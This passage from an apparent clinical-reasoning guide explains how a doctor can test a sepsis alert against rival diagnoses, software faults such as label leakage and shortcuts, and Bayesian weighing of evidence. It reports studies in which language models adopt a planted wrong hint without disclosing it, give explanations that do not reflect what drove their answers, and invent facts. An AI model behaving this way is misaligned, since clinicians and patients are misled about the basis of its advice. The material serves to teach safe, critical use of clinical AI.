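A rival cause worth testing is plausible, would change what the doctor does, and predicts something that the AI's answer does not. Comparing rivals on such predictions resembles what the scientist John Platt called strong inference. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe this as generating plausible alternatives and then systematically gathering data that distinguish them.

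| Rival | Accounts for the findings? | What it predicts more strongly than sepsis does | What would change tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Yes | A strained right heart on ultrasound, a clot on a scan | Treatment for the clot, little or no bolus |
| Cardiac failure | Yes | A weakly pumping heart, fluid in the lungs | No large bolus, drugs to support the heart |
| Bleeding | All but the low oxygen | A falling blood count, a swollen thigh | Blood, a surgeon, no anticoagulant |
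| Bladder infection as the source of sepsis | All but the low oxygen | Bacteria in the urine | Little, perhaps the choice of antibiotic |
| Panic attack | No | Normal blood pressure and oxygen | Reassurance |

The panic attack is a token rival. It explains the patient's fast pulse and breathlessness, but not his blood pressure of 94/60 or his oxygen saturation of 89%. A doctor who writes it down can dismiss it immediately, and doing so doesn't help her decide whether to give the fluid. The bladder infection may well be the right explanation, but it isn't a useful rival either, because he would still have sepsis and the plan would hardly change.

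### Experiments on considering alternatives

Evidence that considering alternatives changes people's judgments comes mostly from studies of students and sports fans. Hirt and Markman (1995) recount in *Multiple Explanation* that Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that telling people to be unbiased did not reduce their bias, but telling them to consider the opposite did. A doctor who only resolves to keep an open mind about the sepsis alert may therefore gain little.

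A diagnosis has no single opposite, however, so it matters whether considering other alternatives helps too. Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in a division, then asked some of them to explain how the Montreal Expos might have won it. Writing that explanation raised their estimate of the Expos' chances to 69%, compared with 46% among fans who explained nothing. Other fans explained an Expos win and then a win by a second team. Their estimate for the Expos was between 45% and 51% if the second team was a plausible winner, but 64% if it was the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well.

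Considering a plausible rival explanation also seemed to bring others to mind. Baseball fans who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked those teams no higher than other fans did. However, they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies went on to win the division. By analogy, a doctor who seriously considers embolism may find it easier to think of cardiac failure.

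In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, students explained a narrow win by a football team and then a convincing win by the same team, or the reverse. This removed the bias as effectively as explaining a win by the opponents. So even writing down the bladder infection might make the software's answer less influential, although the doctor can't use the infection to decide whether to give the bolus. The experiments are a limited guide to diagnosis. Removing the bias meant that participants' estimates matched those of people who had explained nothing, and those estimates may not have been accurate. The participants also wrote their own explanations, whereas the doctor reads one that software has produced.

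Writing down a token, implausible rival cause could be worse than writing down none. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the exercise with basketball. Students who explained a win by the favourite and then a win by a consistently awful team had more confidence in the favourite than students who explained only the favourite's win.

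Seeing a weak option may have a similar effect. In *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, Windschitl and Chambers (2004) asked students how likely it was that pizza was the top choice in a survey of children's favourite dinners. Some students saw only pizza and hamburger, and others also saw eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. Across ten such questions, adding two weak options raised the average rating of the main one from 8.55 to 9.37 on an 11-point scale. The researchers favour a contrast explanation, in which the evidence for pizza looks stronger beside the evidence for grilled fish. Time pressure made the effect larger, which is a concern on a busy ward. The effect did not show up reliably when people gave numerical probabilities, but it did affect how much they said they would bet, and treating a patient is more like placing a bet than stating a probability. The experiments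 did not involve diagnosis, but they give a reason to strike out an unlikely cause such as a panic attack before weighing the evidence for sepsis.

### How many to ask for

Doctors record few alternative diagnoses on their own. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians wrote down an average of 1.28, and fewer when they felt more certain of their first diagnosis. Someone else's suggestion can shorten the list. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, interns considered an average of 1.85 diagnoses when the referral suggested none, 1.52 when it suggested the right one and 1.42 when it suggested a wrong one. Their accuracy did not differ significantly across the three conditions, but the shorter lists fit Pham and colleagues' theory that an early answer keeps others from coming to mind.

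One experiment suggests that requiring a long list of rival causes can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Students who had learned that this side won, and had to say what they would have thought beforehand, put its chance at 58%, which shows hindsight bias. Among those who also had to list ways the other side could have won, the estimate was 54% for students who listed two and 68% for students who listed ten. The researchers think that listing ten was hard, and that students took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003), found that the backfire disappeared when people attributed the difficulty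 to their own lack of knowledge.

A doctor who struggles to think of a sixth rival might similarly conclude that the software must be right. But the finding is shaky. It belongs to a large body of research on "ease of retrieval", in which people list few or many examples of something and then make a judgment. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) pooled this research and found a moderate effect. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) reanalysed the same data and put the typical effect close to zero. It also describes two failures to replicate the original 1991 finding, one preregistered and the other with 1,323 people. According to the same article, Sanna retracted eight papers, including one on ease of retrieval under suspicion of fraud. The retractions don't show that anything is wrong with the Gurkha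 experiment, but they are a reason to want support from other researchers.

The support is mixed. Hirt and colleagues had students name either two or eight other contenders for a title. Among students with a low need for structure, who are comfortable with ambiguity, naming two reduced belief in the favourite more than naming eight did. Among the others, naming eight reduced it more.

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports the most relevant test, in which 186 students each worked through four written medical cases. One group gave a first impression. The others also had to list either two or six alternatives, with the evidence for and against each, before choosing a final diagnosis. Asking for six did not backfire, since confidence changed by about the same amount as when students were asked for two.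 But it did not help much either, because students asked for six produced only about three.

| | First impression only | Two alternatives requested | Six alternatives requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives listed, on average | – | 1.86 | 3.03 |
| First impression correct | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere among those considered | 47% | 70% | 72% |
| Final diagnosis correct | 47% | 42% | 41% |

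In the group asked for two alternatives, listing them raised the chance that the correct diagnosis was written down from 49% to 70%, or roughly 11 percentage points per alternative. The group asked for six listed 1.17 more alternatives on average and reached 72%, a gain of less than 2 points per additional alternative. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

In more than a quarter of the cases in the table, the students considered the correct diagnosis and then chose a different one, a problem that a longer list cannot solve. They changed their first diagnosis in 70 cases, 30 times from wrong to right and 40 times from right to wrong. The overall differences in final accuracy could easily have arisen by chance, and experienced doctors might have chosen better from the same lists. Still, a doctor who has written down good rival diagnoses also has to choose well among them.

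Memory also limits how many rivals she can handle. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, estimates that working memory holds four or five items, and the software's answer is already one of them. A written list relieves her memory, but she still has to keep the rivals in mind while she examines the patient.

Asking for two serious rivals is therefore reasonable, with a third if the first two leave out something dangerous. For this man the two would be pulmonary embolism and cardiac failure, and the third would be bleeding. No experiment has established two as the best number, and the argument for it rests more on the small benefit of longer lists than on the backfire effect. If the doctor can't think of even one rival, she should not treat that as evidence that the software is right. She may not know enough about the condition, in which case she can ask a colleague or a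 language model.

### Asking a language model for rivals

A supplied checklist of diagnoses helps if the correct one is on it. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* describes an experiment in which people who listed alternatives unaided included the correct diagnosis 69% of the time. The figure was 89% with a checklist that contained the correct diagnosis and 66% with one that did not. Difficult cases left the most room for help, since the correct diagnosis appeared on 98% of participants' lists for the easiest case and 45% for the hardest.

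Réa-Neto and Vieira would ask a model which serious conditions could explain the findings, which mechanisms could produce them, which current treatments might be making the patient worse, and which data contradict the doctor's leading hypothesis. The last question reveals the doctor's view to the model, so in a model-first workflow she has to ask it last. The conversation about the man with low blood pressure might run as follows.

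1. Enter all the findings, the drug chart and the fluid chart, without mentioning sepsis or any other diagnosis.
2. Ask for the three or four most serious conditions that could lower both his blood pressure and his oxygen on the third day after a hip replacement, with the mechanism for each.
3. Ask whether any of his current treatments could be causing these findings or hiding others.
4. Ask which findings each condition leaves unexplained, and what observation would best separate it from the rest.
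5. Save the answers, then mention sepsis and ask what counts against it.

Asking for only a few conditions matters more with a model than with a colleague, because a model can list twenty rivals as easily as two, and most of the twenty would be poor. The doctor should apply the same three requirements to the model's suggestions as to her own. She should also check any facts it gives about the patient, since it can invent them.

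Réa-Neto and Vieira's example of the 74-year-old woman on a ventilator shows how a team might handle the suggestions. Before consulting the model, the team had noticed that her lungs were becoming easier to inflate, which was evidence that her existing lung injury was not getting worse. It then checked the two causes the model had added, air and tumour fragments, without ordering further invasive tests. It also considered whether recent bleeding or a very low platelet count made an anticoagulant unsafe.

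The example is an illustration and does not show that asking for rivals improves a diagnosis, since no comparison team worked without the model. The team could also quickly dismiss both rivals the model suggested. If the results of the experiments with duds apply to medicine, dismissing these rivals might have made embolism seem more likely without adding any evidence for it.

The team had itself thought of the stronger rivals, pneumonia caught on the ventilator and fluid overload, but Réa-Neto and Vieira do not explain how it ruled them out. One of the two findings favouring embolism was a raised D-dimer, which they say elsewhere in the article may be uninformative in a critically ill patient with inflammation. They say the evidence made embolism likely enough to test for, and they set a higher standard for treating without confirmation. Yet the team gave the anticoagulant, and they mention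 no scan to look for the clot.

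## Writing down rival reasons for the AI's output

The doctor treating the man with low blood pressure has now listed embolism, cardiac failure and bleeding as rivals to sepsis. These could explain his condition, but they don't explain why the software reported sepsis. It may have done so because he has sepsis, but the same alert could also have appeared because a laboratory result was missing, because a colleague had already ordered tests for infection, or because the software works badly for patients who fall ill after surgery. In any of those cases, the alert would be weaker evidence about his condition than it seems.

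A doctor can easily confuse the cause of an alert with the cause of an illness. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the UK research hub CHAI, describes a hypothetical tool that lists low blood pressure as the main factor behind a sepsis alert. This output shows only that the low reading raised the score, but a doctor may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. A reading of 94/60 would raise the score just as much if a clot had caused it.

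Nobody seems to have tested whether writing down rival reasons for an output improves decisions. The case for writing them down is based on documented faults in clinical software.

### Faulty inputs and shortcuts

A missing or wrong entry in the record can change the output of a sound model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large American supplier of electronic health records. Without a blood count, the model's scores in the first hour of a visit are unreliable, and the developer recommends discarding them. Across four health systems, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it in that first hour without a blood count, so they never had a usable score.

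Other AI tools can put wrong entries in the record. Paulus, Torous and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* that software which listens to consultations and drafts notes can invent facts or attribute them to the wrong person. Clinicians may then copy the error from one note into the next, where a language model summarizing the record could pick it up.

A model can also rely on a shortcut, a feature that happened to accompany the disease in its training data. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) describes an AI system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. It had learned to recognize images from an emergency-room machine, because pneumonia was much more common among patients X-rayed there. This made it more accurate on its developers' data, but the shortcut would be useless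 in a hospital without that machine. Even a correct answer can come from a shortcut. CHAI shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancerous by using the patient's eyeball instead of the tumour.

### Signals from care already ordered

Some inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect. A doctor usually orders blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, because she is worried about infection. If a model uses that order or anything that follows from it, its score may rise because she is worried, an effect researchers call label leakage.

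Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for it in version 1 of the Epic model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores included | AUROC |
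|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before any order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test | 0.47 |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one sepsis-related order, such as for blood cultures, before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers counted only the model's scores from before blood cultures were ordered, the AUROC was 0.53. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

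Leakage probably explains only part of the decline, because the record also contains less information earlier in a stay. A simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also declined, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than the Epic model. A later result is still consistent with leakage. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two emergency departments in 2023, version 1 alerted clinicians a median of zero minutes before the onset of sepsis.

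Version 2 does much better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original in August 2025, so a doctor should find out which version her hospital runs.

### What the model learned to predict, and from whom

Developers train a model on past cases labelled as sepsis or not, and the label is often a stand-in for the disease. They trained Version 2 on labels from the Sepsis-3 definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In the form Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis if organ function worsens around the time clinicians order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. If the man has an embolism, but his doctors send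 cultures and give antibiotics to be safe, his case could be labelled as sepsis. A model trained on such labels partly predicts whom doctors will treat for sepsis, even if it receives no information about their orders.

This also makes a model's accuracy hard to judge once it is in use. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have led clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which would have made some of the alerts count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals introduced version 2, which is some reassurance, although they had all used version 1 before.

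A patient may also differ from those on whom the model works well. Wong and colleagues think version 2 is probably better at detecting sepsis that begins outside hospital. Its AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 60% of cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 at Michigan, where 39% did. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the man with the new hip fell ill on his third day as an inpatient, so the model may be less accurate for him.

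A hospital's overall accuracy figure can also mislead a doctor looking at one score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that version 2 of the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately.

### Treatment advice learned from past treatment

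Records show how patients fared under the care they received, which can make a dangerous condition look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. Models trained to predict which patients with pneumonia would die had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because doctors had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to treat at home, it might have denied these patients the care that kept them alive. The researchers found the pattern in a model whose rules people could read. They chose not to use a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

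Software that recommends treatments can make a related mistake, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. A doctor's reason for giving or withholding a treatment often affects the outcome too, so the treatment may look better or worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 patients have low blood pressure after surgery, and doctors mostly avoid giving a fluid bolus to those with a weak heart.

| | Patients | Received a bolus | Survival with a bolus | Survival without |
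|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal heart | 800 | 720 | 90% | 85% |
| Weak heart | 200 | 20 | 60% | 75% |

Of the 740 patients who received a bolus, 660 survived, or 89%. Of the 260 who did not, 203 survived, or 78%. Software that has no information about their hearts would find an 11-point advantage for the bolus. But if every patient had received one, 84% would have survived, compared with 83% if none had. Boge and Mosig describe the notation that separates the two questions:

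P(survival | bolus) = 89%, but P(survival | do(bolus)) = 84%.

The first is the survival rate among patients whose doctors chose a bolus, and the second is the rate if everyone received one. A randomized trial estimates the second, because chance determines who gets the treatment. Even that average would mislead the doctor if this man has a weak heart, since in the example a bolus lowers such patients' survival from 75% to 60%.

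Treatment advice can be good on average and still poor for patients like him. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model whose advice was good overall but weaker in complex cases. Nothing in the paper suggests that confounding was the reason. The doctor should not assume that her own choice would be better, because physicians without AI chose the optimal treatment in only 47.1% of decisions about complex cases.

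Experience with the software may not reveal the mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians used an AI system that wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. They gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective in them, although those patients recovered at the same rate as the others. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment had no effect.

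### Answers from a language model

A language model can invent a finding or repeat a suggestion from its prompt. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 medical exam questions, with a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases where it chose the hinted option. All three are 2025 models, and the hint was blunter than anything in a typical chart, but a nurse's note that reads "?sepsis" could have a similar effect on a model that summarizes the record.

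Asking a model the same question repeatedly can filter out some suggestions that it merely repeats from the clinician. Lopez and colleagues ran each case through each model 20 times and kept only the suggestions that the model made in more than half of the runs. This reduced the average rate at which models repeated a clinician's potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. Few doctors would ask the same question 20 times, but a hospital could have its software do so.

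### Checking the alert about this man

Some of these faults are easy to look for at the bedside, while others would show up only in data from many patients.

| Possible reason for the alert | What the doctor can check | What the hospital or developer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong input | Measure his blood pressure and oxygen again, and see whether his blood count is back | Which values the software received |
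| Shortcut | Very little | Accuracy on other wards, machines and hospitals |
| Care already ordered | Whether the score rose before or after someone ordered cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics | Accuracy before any such order |
| Poor training label | What the developer counted as sepsis, if the documentation gives it | Accuracy against physicians' reviews of the charts |
| Unfamiliar kind of patient | Whether he differs in an obvious way, here by falling ill after surgery | Accuracy among surgical inpatients |
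| Confounding by indication | Whether randomized trials support the bolus in patients like him | Whether the advice comes from trials or from past records |
| Invention or echo by a language model | Whether each fact is in the chart, and whether the answer changes in a new conversation that omits the suspected diagnosis | How often the model invents facts or repeats suggestions |

The times of earlier orders are worth checking because they take only a minute to find. Suppose a night doctor noticed the man's fast pulse at 6:40, ordered blood cultures and a lactate test, and went home, and the alert appeared at 7:10. The day doctor may take the alert for an independent warning. If the software used those orders, the alert partly reflects the night doctor's suspicion, and she would be counting that suspicion twice. The sequence alone does not prove this, since the man's worsening condition could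 have both prompted the orders and raised the score. But if the alert came before anyone had acted on a suspicion of infection, she can rule this explanation out.

She may also find nothing wrong, which is only weak support for the alert. Wong and colleagues set the threshold for version 2 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Most false alarms may not be caused by any specific fault, because many sick patients without sepsis have readings similar to those of patients with it.

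### Explanations that exposed a fault

Developers often add explanations to their software, hoping clinicians will notice faulty reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this works in a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician was asked to assess nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with a chest X-ray, and decide whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Two cases came without AI, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

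Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. The trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases.

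The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, so they should have revealed the bias. For the model biased by age, they highlighted signs such as low bone density instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

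| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps made no significant difference when the models were biased. When clinicians saw predictions alone, most of the loss in accuracy came from diagnosing a disease the patient did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

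The participants completed an online survey without a patient to examine, and some may not have known how to read a heatmap. Nobody asked them to think of other reasons for the prediction. The study therefore shows that displaying evidence of a fault is not enough, but not whether clinicians would have noticed the fault if they had looked for one.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, and related studies have had mixed results on how useful explanations are. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones.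 *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites another in which heatmaps improved the accuracy of radiologists working with AI by 4.7 percentage points when they looked for lung lesions. That article also accepts that explanations added after the fact cannot reliably reveal a shortcut, so the favourable results do not contradict Jabbour's. An explanation may help a radiologist notice that a model has mistaken a rib for a lesion without revealing that the model's output depends on the patient's age.

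### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

A language model's explanation is harder to use as a check than a heatmap is, because the model writes it the same way it writes any other text. The explanation may be medically accurate and still leave out what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output.

Afolabi and colleagues tested this by asking the models to explain their answers, then removing from the question the facts behind each step of the explanation, one step at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with 150 exam questions on six models, most of them small or open. One question described a newborn with an unusual face and a heart defect, and a model listed both among its reasons. Its answer changed when they removed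 the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features. Across all the questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

These figures probably exaggerate how unfaithful the explanations are. A doctor who diagnoses a clot because of a swollen leg, recent surgery and low oxygen might give the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing, although all three influenced her. The same problem affects Bolla and colleagues' finding that cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They suspect that models reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalize them afterwards. But easy questions tend to contain several clues to the right answer, so removing one would make little difference, and a model that is unsure may change its answer after any change to the question.

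Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Pairs of models in the study gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of reasons overlapped by only 9%. A single model's lists overlapped by 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly, so the 9% figure may partly reflect changes in wording. A doctor therefore can't assume that two models suggesting sepsis reached that answer in different ways and so confirm each other.

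There is still little research on this question in medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the work by Afolabi and colleagues the closest to a solution so far, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's internal computation with its stated reasons.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would discourage people from asking models for their reasons. They note that the "reasoning" users see is often a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model. Their argument is convincing if the doctor wants to know why the model answered as it did, but less so if she wants ideas about the patient. When a model attributes the man's low oxygen to pneumonia, she can look for pneumonia on an X-ray whether or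 not that reasoning produced the answer.

### Changing the input instead of asking

Asking what would change the model's answer may seem more revealing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked the same six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct, and then to answer the new version. One model succeeded on a question about the dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, by doubling the patient's weight, which raised the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Another changed the patient in a question about bowel disease from a man to a woman, but then gave the same answer as before.

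Of the 900 attempts, 25.3% were valid. The best model succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. Two of the six models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinicians checked their judgments. GPT-4o-mini did most of the judging, including for some of its own changes. The test may also have been too hard, because the researchers chose each new answer by its position in the list of options, and there may be no small change that leads to some of those answers. Still, the low success rate is a reason not to rely on a model's account of what would change its answer.

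A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. If a language model reading the man's record suggests sepsis, the doctor can start a new conversation in a tool her hospital has approved, leave out the blood cultures, the antibiotics and any mention of suspected infection, and ask again. She should remove them all at once, since any one could be enough to produce the same answer. She should also run each version a few times, because answers can vary by chance. If sepsis ranks lower only when these signs of her colleagues' suspicion are missing, the first answer probably depended a good deal on that suspicion. She usually can't do this with a built-in sepsis score, which takes its data directly from the record, but the hospital could do it on a test copy of the system.

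## Comparing the explanations against the evidence

The doctor has three explanations left for the man's low blood pressure and low oxygen: sepsis (the software's answer), pulmonary embolism and cardiac failure. She has set bleeding aside because his thigh is soft and a repeat test showed no fall in his blood count. She now has to work out which of the three the evidence best supports.

A table with a column for each explanation and a row for each finding helps her compare them. In each cell, she estimates how often a patient like him would have that finding if that explanation were true. Suppose his chest X-ray is clear and one calf is swollen, on the side opposite his new hip. Swelling on the operated side would mean less because it is common after surgery. The figures here, like all the others for this patient, are illustrative.

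| | Sepsis | Pulmonary embolism | Cardiac failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pulse | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Swollen calf | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Clear chest X-ray | 20% | 60% | 10% |

She should fill in the table one row at a time. The row for the fast pulse shows that this finding is equally common in all three conditions. If she worked down the sepsis column instead, the fast pulse would look like support for sepsis, since most such patients with sepsis have one.

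### Findings that separate the explanations

A finding that is equally probable under every explanation does not help choose between them. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, illustrates this with a medical example. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it is little help in determining which illness the patient has.

Findings that are about equally common under both explanations do little to distinguish between them, however many there are. For example, a sepsis alert may list a fast pulse, low blood pressure and raised lactate as supporting findings, but all three are about as common in a man with a large clot.

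A finding can fit every explanation and still favor one of them. A temperature of 37.9 °C fits all three explanations, but if it is twice as common in sepsis as in the other two, it is modest evidence for sepsis. Recording only whether each finding fits would miss this.

The doctor should therefore look for findings whose rows contain very different numbers. In the table, a swollen calf is eight times as common with an embolism as with sepsis, because the clot has usually come from a leg vein. She should also consider what she would learn from the opposite result. The table lists normal calves in 60% of patients with an embolism, so a normal calf would have been only weak evidence against a clot. Absent findings belong in the table too. If the patient had sepsis from pneumonia, the X-ray would usually show a patch in the lung, so the absence of a patch counts against the software's answer.

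### Bayes' rule

The table does not yet show the prior for each explanation, meaning its probability before the doctor takes the new findings into account. Réa-Neto and Vieira illustrate why she needs these priors with troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The same raised value means something different in a young person with unusual chest pain than in an older adult with septic shock. Suppose the patient's operation, vital signs and blood tests lead her to put sepsis at 50%, embolism at 30% and cardiac failure at 20%.

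The calculation is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary patients like him.

| | Sepsis | Pulmonary embolism | Cardiac failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Those with a swollen calf | 25 | 120 | 20 | 165 |
| Those with a swollen calf and a clear X-ray | 5 | 72 | 2 | 79 |

Of the 79 patients with both findings, 72 have an embolism, so the probability of embolism is about 91%, with sepsis at 6% and cardiac failure at 3%. The software's answer was the most likely explanation before the doctor looked at the patient's legs, but it is now much less likely than embolism. The swollen calf alone would have raised the probability of embolism from 30% to 73%, while a normal calf would have lowered it only to 22%.

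The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. For a finding *E* and explanations *H*₁ to *H*ₙ, the probability of explanation *H*ᵢ once the finding is known is

P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*H*ᵢ) × P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) ÷ [P(*H*₁) × P(*E* | *H*₁) + … + P(*H*ₙ) × P(*E* | *H*ₙ)].

P(*H*ᵢ) is the prior and P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) is the number in the cell. Dividing by the sum in brackets makes the results add up to 100%, which assumes that exactly one of the listed explanations is true. If the man might have pneumonia and cardiac failure together, that combination needs its own column. An explanation missing from the table gets no probability, however well it fits the evidence.

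The doctor can compare two explanations using the likelihood ratio, which is one cell in a row divided by another. She multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each finding. For embolism against sepsis, the starting odds are 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6. The swollen calf has a ratio of 8 and the clear X-ray has a ratio of 3, so the final odds are 0.6 × 8 × 3 = 14.4 to 1.

Only these ratios matter. If she halved every number in the calf row, the answer would stay the same. She therefore needs to know roughly how much more common a swollen calf is with an embolism than with the other two conditions, but not the exact percentage of such patients with an embolism who have one (40% here).

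The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so we can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. The table below gives weights in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them.

| | Embolism against sepsis | Embolism against cardiac failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| Fast pulse | 0 | 0 |
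| Swollen calf | +9.0 | +6.0 |
| Clear chest X-ray | +4.8 | +7.8 |
| Total | +11.6 (14 to 1) | +15.6 (36 to 1) |

Scoring the findings this way gives the worthless one a zero and shows the doctor which carries the most weight. The calf is the main evidence against sepsis, and the X-ray is the main evidence against cardiac failure. Some software, described in a later section, calculates these weights.

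### How wrong the inputs can be

The calculation assumes that the findings are independent under each explanation. For example, it treats septic patients with a swollen calf as no more or less likely than other septic patients to have a clear chest X-ray. That may be false, because an infection in the leg would explain the swelling and make a clear X-ray more likely. Suppose 60% of septic patients with a swollen calf have a clear X-ray, rather than 20%. The probability of sepsis then rises from 6% to 17%, and the probability of embolism falls from 91% to 81%.

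The inputs are also guesses, so the doctor should change them and see whether the answer survives.

| Change to the inputs | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| A swollen calf occurs in 20% of sepsis, not 5% | 77% |
| A clear X-ray occurs in 50% of sepsis, not 20% | 83% |
| Priors are 70% sepsis, 10% embolism, 20% cardiac failure | 73% |
| All three changes together | 25% |

Embolism stays well ahead after any one of these changes, but making them all together puts sepsis back in the lead, at 73%. Changing inputs one at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is, because someone who favours one explanation may well err in the same direction on every input. The doctor should try at least one version in which all the doubtful figures favour the rival.

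### Counting the software's alert once

The alert is also a finding, so it could have its own row in the man's table. Suppose it appears for 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and does not appear for 70% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). It then appears for 30% of patients without sepsis, so its likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7 in favour of sepsis. Adding the row would raise the probability of sepsis from 6% to 15% and lower that of embolism to 82%.

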